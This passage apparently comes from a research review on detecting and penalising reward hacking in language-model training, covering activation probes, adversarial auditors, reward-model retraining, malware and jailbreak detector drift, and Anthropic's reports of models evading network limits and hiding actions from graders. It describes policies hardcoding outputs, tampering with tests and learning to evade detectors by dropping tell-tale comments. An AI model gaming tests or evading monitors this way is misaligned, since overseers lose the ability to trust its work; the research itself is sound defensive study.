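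The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the probe's score. Some experiments used only problems with correct tests. Others added copies of the same problems with a wrong expected answer in the visible tests, so that only an exploit could pass. The table shows results on 60 new problems with correct tests, for a version of the probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

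| Training problems | λ | Cheating among passing solutions, no penalty | With penalty | Honest passes per attempt, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 10 | 85% | 4.7% | 8.3% | 28.7% |
| Correct tests | 2 | 85% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 28.7% |
| Some wrong tests | 10 | 82% | 2.7% | 8.2% | 27.4% |
| Some wrong tests | 1 | 82% | 30% | 8.2% | 23.1% |
| Some wrong tests | 0.5 | 82% | 81% | 8.2% | 9.5% |

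In all settings with λ at 2 or 10, the probes reduced cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. The policies also did more real work, although over a third of their honest passing solutions failed hidden tests. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, gave similar results, with cheating at 4% instead of 96%.

The main probe's AUC on the policy's own passing solutions was 0.999 in the first 20 steps and 0.94 in steps 61 to 120. The second figure has a wide interval, from 0.79 to 1.00, because only 36 exploits remained to measure it on. In runs that continued to step 360, the AUC was 0.98 over the last 120 steps. A successful penalty makes the detector hard to evaluate because it leaves few exploits to test the detector on.

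### Why λ of 1 or less leaks

An exploit that passes the tests earns 1 − λψₑ and an honest failure earns −λψₕ, where ψₑ and ψₕ are their detector scores. The exploit is ahead whenever

λ · (ψₑ − ψₕ) < 1.

The difference between an exploit's score and an honest failure's score can't exceed 1, so a λ of 1 or less can't make the exploit's reward lower than the failure's. At λ = 0.5, exploits had an average score of 0.88 and failures 0.16, which gives rewards of 0.56 and −0.08. At λ = 1, the scores were 0.89 and 0.05, and the rewards 0.11 and −0.05. With these scores, λ would have to exceed about 1.2 to make the average reward for exploits lower than for failures. Honest solutions that pass still get a higher reward than exploits, so the remaining incentive to exploit matters most on problems that the policy can't solve honestly.

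At λ = 0.5, the penalty was too small to stop the cheating, even though the probe separated exploits from honest work perfectly. In runs that continued to step 240, cheating rose to 95% of passing solutions while the probe's AUC stayed at 1.00. At λ = 1, cheating with the same probe fell to 0.7% in steps 140 to 240 and 0% in steps 260 to 360, but with a second kind of probe it persisted at about 51%. Jiang and colleagues cannot explain why their own probe did worse than the second one at λ = 0.5, where cheating at 120 steps was 81% with their probe and 53% with the second.

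The standard penalty in Wong and colleagues' experiments was exactly at this boundary. An exploit that the detector caught earned 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 points, the same as honest code that compiled but failed. Compared with failing honestly, the policy therefore lost nothing by trying an exploit, and it gained 3 points whenever the detector missed one.

### Penalties that discourage answering

The second kind of probe appends a question to the model's solution, asking whether the model responded truthfully, and reads the activations after the fixed answer "Yes". An early version was trained on labels that left out many failed exploits. Late in the 120-step runs at λ = 10, honest solutions that passed received an average penalty of 1.99 points, about twice the reward for passing.

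| Step | Attempts with no solution | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 41% | 18% |
| 240 | 74% | 7% |
| 360 | 90% | 2% |

By step 360, none of these policies cheated, but most of them did almost nothing at all. This is close to the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw with their strongest penalty. Refitting the probe on the completed labels largely fixed the problem, and honest passes were at 26% in the last 100 steps. The main probe penalised honest work much less, but honest passes under its penalty also fell, from 31% in the first 120 steps to 20% in the last 100 of the longer runs. The exploit rate alone would not show these effects on honest work.

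### A text classifier that failed and one that did not

The penalty based on word counts was the only one clearly evaded in this study. Between steps 121 and 240, exploits made up 46% of passing solutions in training, and the classifier scored 339 of 344 exploits below 0.5. Most of the original exploits had named the shortcut in a comment, while most of the new ones had no comments. AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, but the later figure is imprecise, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.78, because most of the exploits came from a few runs.

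Both studies found that policies stopped describing their exploits in comments once this was penalised. Comments are easy to remove because the program runs the same without them. Jiang and colleagues also built a classifier from 22 features of the code and tests, such as whether the expected answers appear in the program. Policies trained against it had not evaded it by step 240, when its AUC was 0.98 and only about 1% of passing solutions cheated. A program that prints memorised answers has to contain them in some form, so this feature is harder to fake. Text classifiers used as penalties therefore do not always fail, but it matters whether the exploit needs the evidence they rely on.

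Held-out detectors did better in these runs than in the study with four judges. The probe, which was left out of the reward, still flagged 96% of the exploits that evaded the word counts, and the 22-feature classifier, also left out, had an AUC of 0.91 on them. Both relied on different evidence from the detector in the reward, while the four judges all read the same text with the same instructions. Two studies can't establish a rule, but they suggest choosing a held-out detector for how much its method differs from that of the detector in the reward, as well as for its accuracy.

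### Limits of transfer

The probe's success in training does not mean that it recognises exploits in general. Its AUC was 0.99 on unfamiliar exploits in the solution code but only 0.76 to 0.82 on unfamiliar test tampering. Jiang and colleagues also applied two versions of the probe, without retraining, to a new environment of short Python functions. The version that learns token weights had an AUC of 0.917, but the main probe reached only 0.634. The main probe's average score was 0.018 for exploits and 0.001 for honest solutions, so an ordinary threshold would have flagged almost nothing. The main probe did better when both versions were trained only on problems with editable tests and then applied to read-only problems, with an AUC of 0.959 against 0.671. Cross-validation on the original data had also favoured the main probe, so it did not predict that probe's failure in the new environment.

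That experiment changed both the environment and the model that wrote the solutions. Qwen3.5-4B wrote them, and Qwen3-8B only read them. The exploits and honest solutions came from different policies, so a probe could have gained or lost accuracy by responding to their style. Changing only the prompt, by removing the permission to cheat, did little harm. The probes kept an AUC of 0.96 or more, although the main probe's recall on the 37 read-only exploits was 73% at a strict threshold.

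### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in at least six ways that could affect the outcome.

| | Wong and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-4B | Mainly Qwen3-8B |
| How exploits arose | Emerged in training without encouragement | The prompt permitted them |
| Training data for the main probe | Deception in unrelated tasks | 133,009 coding attempts by the same model in similar environments |
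| Standard penalty | Fixed amount for a flag, equal to the reward for passing | Proportional to the score, up to 2 or 10 times the reward for passing |
| Responses per training run | 102,400 | 960, or 2,880 in the longest runs |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | 0.1, or 0.0001 in one setting |

The probe's training data is the most plausible explanation. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on their own environment, it also suppressed hacking, but it drifted on new seeds. Jiang and colleagues found less sign of drift in their probe. They compared how activations differed between exploits and honest solutions, first in the original model and then in the trained one. Over the generated code, which their probe reads, the pattern of differences stayed nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. The similarity was only 0.61 at the single position that the truthfulness question uses. Averaging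 over hundreds of tokens may account for part of that gap.

Penalty size is another possible explanation, since the standard penalty in one study was at the threshold below which the other study's penalties let some hacking through. It can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the penalty in the first study reduced hacking but also made some runs collapse.

The number of steps can be a misleading measure of run length. Jiang and colleagues' longest runs had 360 steps, almost as many as the 400 in the other study, but drew only eight responses per step instead of 256. The policy therefore had about 36 times fewer chances to find an exploit that the probe misses. Evading the word counts took fewer than 2,000 responses, so short runs can reveal an easy evasion but may miss a hard one.

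Permission to cheat may have made exploits easier to detect, because a model that is allowed to cheat tends to label its shortcuts. It also made exploits common from the start, so the penalty could act on them before the policy had settled on any that the probe missed. In a smaller experiment without such permission, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on short functions with one visible test and a small penalty for long code. Seven of ten runs ended in hacking without a detector, compared with two of ten with a truthfulness probe at λ = 10. A detector penalty can evidently reduce exploits even when the model has no permission to cheat, though it did so less completely here than in the main experiment.

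The KL coefficient seems less important. Lowering it to 0.0001, below the value in the other study, still left cheating at only 2.8% over 120 steps.

Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) finds that a model trained on preferences with a lie detector can become honest or learn to evade the detector. When the researchers examined one example closely, the detector responded mostly to whether a statement was true, even on text unlike its training data. But it also relied partly on superficial features, and the researchers could reword a response by hand to mislead it without changing the response's meaning. A detector can therefore generalise well and still have weaknesses that a model could learn to exploit during training.

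No experiment has isolated any of these differences. Each group worked only in its own environment, where Wong and colleagues varied the penalty and the probe's training data, and Jiang and colleagues varied the penalty and the type of detector. Neither group tested the other's probe or prompt. One could test whether the second study's success depends on the prompt and the short runs by training a probe on attempted exploits from the first environment and using it there for all 102,400 responses, with a penalty well above the reward for passing.

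## Training or retraining the detector against a changing policy

Wong et al. and Jiang et al. trained their detectors on exploits that no policy had adapted to evade the detectors, and then froze them. A developer can instead train a detector against an opponent that tries to evade it, or retrain it as the policy changes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* takes the first approach, because a checker trained only on a fixed set of errors can overlook unfamiliar ones, and errors become harder to notice as the model being checked improves. Most of the experiments on these two approaches concern reward models, which can fail as exploit detectors do when the policy finds responses that score better than they should.

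### The Hacker and the Auditor

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), the method of Beigi and colleagues, has two stages. In the first, two models train against each other while the reward model stays frozen. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write responses the reward model overrates. The Auditor is a small neural network that reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. In the second stage, the developer freezes the Auditor and uses it to gate the reward of the policy they intend to use.

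The Auditor uses activations because the reward alone is little help in telling exploits from genuine responses. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones had an average reward of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, but the activations behind those scores still differed.

The Hacker starts from the same model as the later policy, so that it will find the exploits the policy would find. Its training maximises the average of

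R(x, y) + 0.5 · log A(x, y) − 0.1 · KL(Hacker ‖ starting model).

The middle term rewards evasion. A response with A = 0.9 loses 0.05 points, and one with A = 0.1 loses 1.15. The KL term keeps the Hacker from writing gibberish that happens to score well.

The two models train in alternation. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor gets one update for every five of the Hacker's. After that, the Auditor gets an update only while its average confidence in the Hacker's recent responses is above 0.5, which means the Hacker is succeeding. The Hacker trains against a running average of past Auditors instead of the latest one. Each update moves this average 0.5% of the way to the latest version, so the average takes about 140 updates to close half of a gap.

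The Auditor trains on a mixture of new responses and earlier ones from a replay buffer, which holds up to 1,000 responses that earned a high reward and got past the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues call this a form of fictitious play, but fictitious play keeps every past move, whereas a full buffer discards the examples that the Auditor now catches easily. The Auditor could later lose the ability to catch them. The buffer does help. When it held up to 250 responses, the final policy cheated on 25.0% of coding problems, compared with 18.4% for 1,000 and 18.1% for 2,000.

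### Labels without a labeller

The Auditor's genuine examples are responses that people preferred in the reward model's training data, and its exploit examples come from the Hacker. Some Hacker responses are good, so Beigi and colleagues label as exploits only those that have a suspiciously high reward and do not fit the direction in the activations that represents human preference for that prompt. Compared with labeling every Hacker response as an exploit, this raised the Auditor's average AUC from 0.74 to 0.82 and cut code gaming from 27.9% to 18.4%. Labels checked with each task's own metrics did no better, with an AUC of 0.80 and code gaming at 19.8%.

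The genuine examples and the exploits still come from different models, so the Auditor may partly learn to recognise the Hacker's style. This could matter in the second stage, when honest responses come from a policy that started as the same model as the Hacker. A separate test ruled out a different shortcut, judging responses by how well they fit the preference direction. When genuine responses fitted that direction poorly and exploits fitted it well, the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. That test does not show whether the Auditor relies on the Hacker's style.

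### Results of gating

The table gives the rates of two exploits for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming includes hardcoding outputs and manipulating tests.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without the Auditor | Trained with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Code gaming | 4.2% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

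Sycophancy stayed at its starting level, but code gaming still became about four times as common as before training. The policies also became more helpful and solved more programming problems. In a third task, where the reward model favoured long answers, the average length fell from 347 tokens to 162.

Some of this improvement may not depend on detection. An Auditor trained on randomly chosen negative examples had an average AUC of only 0.58, yet code gaming still fell to 39.6%, a drop nearly half as large as the full improvement. Gating shrinks rewards, which weakens optimisation. If the Auditor gave every response a confidence of 0.5, at γ = 2 all rewards would shrink to a quarter of their size, which would have the same effect on the best policy as quadrupling the KL coefficient.

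Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and length (AUC 0.75 to 0.77) but poorly to or from code gaming (0.55 to 0.62). Hacking, however, did transfer between code gaming and sycophancy. A Hacker trained only on code gaming had a sycophancy rate of 58.7% instead of 36.2%, and one trained only on sycophancy gamed 28.3% of coding problems instead of 4.2%. A policy trained on one task could therefore learn to exploit another, where an Auditor trained on the first task would be of little use.

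### Is it safe to freeze the Auditor?

Beigi and colleagues give two reasons for freezing the Auditor in the second stage. It has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, so it should withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. And if the Auditor kept changing, the policy's training target would change with it, which could destabilise training.

Their experiments partly support the first reason. When they lowered the weight on evasion from 0.5 to 0.1, the Hacker was a weaker opponent and code gaming in the final policy rose from 18.4% to 29.6%. When they trained the Hacker on the gated reward, the same kind of reward the policy receives, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. Their explanation is that a gated reward is high for any response with a high score and a high A, including good ones, so it steers the Hacker towards legitimate responses.

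But under the paper's settings, the gated reward still gives the policy a strong incentive to raise the Auditor's score. In one of the paper's tests, A averaged 0.21 for exploits and 0.89 for genuine responses. Raising A from 0.21 to 0.89 adds 0.72 points to the Hacker's reward. For a policy with a proxy reward of 0.9 and γ = 2, it adds 0.9 · (0.89² − 0.21²) = 0.67. The policy's KL coefficient is 0.05, half the Hacker's, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model is smaller. Dividing each gain by its KL coefficient, as in the formula for the optimal policy, gives 7.2 for the Hacker and 13.5 for the policy. If both stages use the same reward scale, the second stage exerts more pressure to raise the score over this range.

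The Hacker has a stronger incentive than the policy to raise A only where the Auditor is almost certain of an exploit. For example, raising A from 0.01 to 0.21 gains the Hacker 1.5 points and the policy 0.04.

A policy can also get the gain by working honestly, so the calculation does not predict evasion. But it does mean that the claim of milder pressure depends on whether the policy can solve the problem honestly. On problems it can't solve, evasion is the only way to get the full reward.

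Beigi and colleagues do not report the Auditor's accuracy on the policy's responses throughout the second stage, which would be the most direct test. They measured hacking rates with separate metrics, which would have revealed widespread evasion, and found that true performance generally kept pace with the proxy reward. However, the rates do not show what kind of exploits remain. In the coding task, exploits that the Auditor detects keep only about 7% of their reward, so the remaining 18.4% hacking rate may come mostly from exploits it misses.

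Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked their detectors after training by running them on stored responses. Checking the Auditor this way would reveal nothing, because the frozen reward model always produces the same activations for the same text. Researchers would instead have to collect new responses from the trained policy, label them with the task's own metrics and compare the labels with the Auditor's scores.

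They compared the Auditor with a retrained reward model, which left code gaming 13.9 points higher than the Auditor did. They argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor gates every response in real time. But a frozen Auditor is also a one-time fix, and a reward model also scores every response. The comparison supports using the Auditor but provides little evidence about whether freezing it is safe.

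### Accuracy figures that do not match

The Auditor's reported error rates are too low to be consistent with its reported AUCs. In the sycophancy task, it misclassified 6.8% of one group and 8.6% of the other. If it catches 91.4% of exploits and passes 93.2% of genuine responses, it ranks every caught exploit above every passed genuine response. These pairs are 0.914 · 0.932 = 85% of all pairs of an exploit and a genuine response, so the AUC must be at least 0.85 even if every other pair is ranked in the wrong order.

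| Task | False-positive rate | Missed exploits | Lowest possible AUC | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6.8% | 8.6% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Length | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Code gaming | 5.6% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The two sets of figures therefore can't describe the same Auditor on the same test data. The error rates probably come from a test with 500 exploits and 500 genuine responses. The average scores in that test were 0.21 for exploits and 0.89 for genuine responses, which imply that at γ = 2 exploits would keep about 4% of their reward and genuine responses about 79%. These percentages are close to the 6% and 82% reported with the error rates for sycophancy. The genuine responses in that test came from the same collection as the Auditor's training examples, which may have made them easy to recognise.

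If scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.82 corresponds to about 42% recall at a false-positive rate of 6.8%, not 91%.

### Retraining on adversarial examples

Training against an opponent can also improve the reward model itself. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored high and a second scored very low. They kept only the responses on which the two disagreed far more than usual, paired each with an ordinary response, and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

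Disagreement replaces a human label here, but it is reliable only when extreme. Its correlation with true quality was close to zero (−0.05) on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial ones.

The attack worked on three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human raters judged the adversarial response worse in 79% to 100% of cases. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, and another to responses without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, whereas Wong and colleagues' four judges shared weaknesses.

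Policies trained on the new reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual, although their best performance improved only slightly. A static test would not have shown most of this benefit, since the reward model's score on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The reward model was frozen while the policy trained, so this is evidence that adversarial training keeps a frozen reward model useful for longer, but not that it can stay frozen indefinitely.

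Attacks stopped succeeding after two rounds, but this is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Bukharin and colleagues used the same kind of attack each time. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the randomised image detector also failed, but their revised attack succeeded. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, probably because the examples were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

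### New labels in every round

Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they gather preferences between the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model, train the policy again and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences in place of human labellers, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. Each round added preferences for 1,000 prompts.

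In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at high KL, and the gap between it and the proxy reward had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every design.

Training on the labels from all rounds worked best. The amount of data seems to matter more than any forgetting of earlier failures by the reward model. When the number of labels was held constant, a sample drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest labels alone.

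The choice of starting policy had a larger effect, and resetting the policy to the original model in every round gave the best results. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its responses had become less varied, so training had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters worked better on average but did not fix the worst runs. A developer who retrains a detector only after exploits have become dominant may therefore also have to discard the policy.

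They also note that the convergence result from performative prediction does not apply here, because the policy can respond too strongly to a small change in the reward model.

### Reusing old labels

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model by reweighting the old comparisons, as described earlier, so they need no new labels or responses. In principle, they should retrain it after every policy update, but that would take too much computation, so they retrain it after every 100,000 training samples.

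Raw weights varied too much to use with language models, so the researchers flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001 and also capped the ratios. With these settings, no comparison's weight could rise by more than about half a percent, though it could fall further for comparisons that the new policy would almost never produce. The correction is therefore much smaller than the theory requires.

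On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% after three rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Resetting the estimate of expected reward | 60.0% |
| Measuring KL from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

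Changing the KL term to let the policy move further from the original model accounted for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gain. That leaves only about 4 points for the reweighted reward model, and results varied by two or three points between runs. Gains had nearly stopped by the fifth round, when the result rose from 74.4% to 74.9%.

Retraining the reward model more often made the results worse, which is surprising because frequent updates should give the policy less time to exploit an outdated model. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the cause is the algorithm's estimate of expected reward, which must be relearned after each update and is inaccurate at first. GRPO uses group averages instead, so frequent retraining may do less harm there.

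### Costs and blind spots

| Method | New human labels | Added computation | Exploits it can't learn to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker and Auditor | None | Training the Hacker and the Auditor | Those the Hacker doesn't find |
| Adversarial examples | None | 672 GPU-hours instead of 224 | Those that both reward models overrate |
| New labels in every round | Every round | A full training run per round | Those the labeller misjudges |
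| Reweighted old labels | None | 653 minutes instead of 549 | Those missing from the old data |

Reweighting takes the fewest resources but adds no information about new exploits. The two adversarial methods look for new exploits without human help, but training an opponent takes about as much compute as training a policy, and both methods rely on an automatic rule to decide what counts as an exploit. If every existing model scores an exploit too highly, only new labels can correct the error, and only if the labeller recognises the exploit.

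The experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the labeller is wrong. Wolf and colleagues used the same large reward model to provide the labels and to measure true quality, as did Ackermann and colleagues in their main experiments. An exploit that misleads the reward model would therefore count as an improvement in their results.

Bukharin and colleagues' tests show how much the choice of labeller can matter. Human raters confirmed 83% of the attacks on one reward model, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. If Llama 405B had labelled the training data, it would have missed most of these exploits.

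*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay on how to structure training, argues that this problem will get worse as models improve. A policy can get unlimited feedback from the reward model, but the reward model has only a limited supply of human judgements of what people want. Training the two against each other does not remove this imbalance, because people must still decide ambiguous cases. The essay still predicts that adversarial training will work in the short term, because judging a response is often easier than producing one and each human label may generalise further than each reward the policy receives.

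Developers can also respond to new exploits by repairing the environment. During the training described in *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's staff regularly audited the agent's work for shortcuts that earlier checks had missed, then fixed the environments and restricted access. A grader also set the reward for confirmed exploits to zero. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of the agent's runs throughout, though that figure excludes any exploits the detection process missed. Closing a loophole stops the exploit even if a detector would have missed it, but someone has to notice the loophole first.

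## Deployed detectors followed over time

Training experiments usually last a few hundred steps and study one model at a time, while records of deployed detectors cover months or years and include attacks by real people or production models. The longest records come from malware detectors, where a malicious app corresponds to an exploit, a harmless app to an honest response, and each year's malware to a generation of exploits.

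### Testing on later malware

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked why published Android malware detectors had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of up to 0.99 when malware was clearly still a problem. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two well-known detectors. Drebin uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another.

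They propose three rules for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The malware and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates, since otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must match real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

| Test design | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
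| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Tested on apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A random split puts members of nearly every malware family into the training data, much as random splits of reward-hack benchmarks mix their sources. Both detectors recognised older malware better than newer malware, so the direction of time also matters.

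The third rule can change the result even more. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid mostly on malware and kept the dates in order, its F1 was 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.96 when 90% were. Its recall stayed about the same, but the second test had far fewer harmless apps for it to flag by mistake.

AUT (area under time) averages a detector's monthly scores so that detectors can be compared over a whole test period. A deep-learning detector that used Drebin's features had an AUT of 0.64 over two years, compared with 0.58 for Drebin itself, although Drebin was better in the first few months. The better choice therefore depends on how soon the developer can retrain.

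### A decade of Android apps

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. The table shows the detector that did best on those two months.

| | Held-back months | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
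| Recall | 98% | 49% | 36% |
| False-positive rate | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| AUC | 0.996 | 0.741 | 0.780 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

False alarms became rarer while the detector missed more and more malware, so someone who judged the detector by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving.

AUC was slightly higher in the last period than in the one before, even though recall was lower. On a second collection of Android apps, AUC fell only from 0.989 to 0.957 over several years, while recall fell from 78% to 55%. The old detector could still rank apps fairly well, but its threshold was out of date. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found a more extreme case after direct backpropagation, when their detector still separated exploit tokens from others but flagged none of them. In both cases, choosing a better threshold would require labelled examples from the new period.

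The decline was uneven. F1 had a standard deviation of 27 to 28 percentage points across years and repeated runs, partly because it depends on the share of malware, which was unusually low in some years. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on that share.

*McNdroid* (2026) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013, using combinations of features from an app's code, its behaviour when run and its internal structure. These detectors got worse in later years, but held up better than the best detector that used only one kind of feature. The rate of decline also varies by file type. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), who extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and five years, found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps.

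### Adaptation or ordinary change?

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that attackers modify malware both to add functions and to evade detection. Android and harmless apps also change, so a drop in a detector's score does not show how much each of these changes contributed.

Some of the change is certainly adaptation. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until nothing is flagged. But the detectors in *TESSERACT* and *LAMDA* were research copies trained on stored apps, so malware developers could not have tested against them. Any evasion in those results was aimed at other detectors and happened to work on these too. A detector whose scores are part of a policy's reward faces much more direct pressure. *TESSERACT* describes deliberate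 attacks on a detector as a worst case of drift, which suggests that its figures do not measure that case.

Both studies labelled an app harmless if no antivirus engine flagged it and malware if at least four did, and they dropped the apps in between. Malware that evaded every engine was therefore labelled harmless, and a detector that caught it would be scored as raising a false alarm. Recall in these studies is the share of apps already flagged by at least four engines that the detector also caught.

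### How much retraining helps

Pendlebury and colleagues also retrained the two detectors every month. When they could label only a limited number of apps, they chose those with the least certain classifications. The table gives the AUT for F1 over two years.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
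| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For Drebin, labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the benefit of labelling all of them. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, labelling 1% of a month's apps would take less than half a day, and labelling all of them would take about 37 days. Even with every app labelled, both detectors scored well below their results on a random split, because each month brought malware they had not seen.

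These gains may be somewhat overstated. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and the researchers used apps old enough to have settled verdicts. A company that retrained every month would have to use less reliable labels for its newest apps, the ones it most needs to classify correctly.

Choosing uncertain apps to label works only if the detector's confidence is a good guide to its errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) warns that this relationship is especially likely to break down as the data change. Pendlebury and colleagues' results show that it cannot be assumed. When they had the detectors set aside low-confidence apps for later inspection instead of labelling them, Drebin's AUT rose to 0.72, but MaMaDroid's fell to 0.28. Labelling only uncertain responses would also miss any exploit that the detector confidently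 scores as honest, which is a reason to label some responses at random as well.

Other researchers avoid new human labels by letting the detector label its own training data. *ADAPT* (2025) reports consistent improvements from this approach on five malware datasets. *LFreeDA* (2025), which works on Windows malware, matched leading methods that had true labels for 300 of the newer samples.

### Attacks on chatbots

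A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts dated from February to December 2023. The ordinary prompts came from real users, but most of the jailbreak traffic was simulated. The researchers took 76 jailbreak templates from archived copies of a website where users voted on them. For each day they drew ten, favouring templates that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and later added a different harmful request to each. This produced 3,000 prompts, an average of about 40 per template. The remaining jailbreaks came mainly from online forums and prompt-sharing sites.

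A small language model fine-tuned on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. It declined much more slowly than the detectors in the malware studies, perhaps because people kept using popular jailbreak templates.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on all the prompts so far, using its own verdicts as labels after the first month. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the frozen detector. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better.

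This worked only when the first detector was good enough. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Human labels at the start | Frozen | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

With one week of initial labels, the detector performed slightly worse after retraining on its own predictions than it did without retraining. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining still helped slightly, but retraining every two months did not.

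Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the data about which the detector was least certain. Recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, below that of the frozen detector. Selecting data this way had worked well for malware, but there antivirus engines supplied the labels, not the detector itself. A detector that labels its own data is most likely to mislabel the cases it is least certain about, and it then trains on those errors.

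The updated detector also failed on new kinds of attack. For two automated methods that do not appear in the dataset, it caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that had produced harmful answers. A second detector, which needed no training, caught 51% and 79%. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, and checks whether a model now answers them. It therefore tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording, much as hidden tests check whether a program works. On the original dataset, it was less accurate than the updated detector, but its performance did not decline over time.

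Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. That assumption fails when the detector's score is part of the model's reward. Retraining the detector on its own verdicts would then add the exploits it missed to its training data, labelled as honest. This self-labelling is therefore better suited to a detector used only for monitoring, and only while exploits change gradually.

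### Anthropic's detectors from one model to the next

Anthropic has described how its detection of reward hacking changed between generations of its Claude models. These are the company's accounts of its own work, not controlled comparisons. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic did not notice that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to reward hack until late in training. It then started building detection tools and changed them with each generation, expanding from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every training environment before and during training.

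Tools based on Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, handled much of the review of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. They summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how concerning each one was, and researchers read many of the results. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In a sample of 300,000 episodes, that would be about 150 attempts and 30 successes. Exploits this rare seldom appear in experiments with a few thousand responses.

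Such percentages include only what the older model and the researchers detected. In one training episode, an analysis of the new model's internal activity showed it reasoning about how to hide certain actions from the grader, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. A detector that read only the transcript would not have had that evidence.

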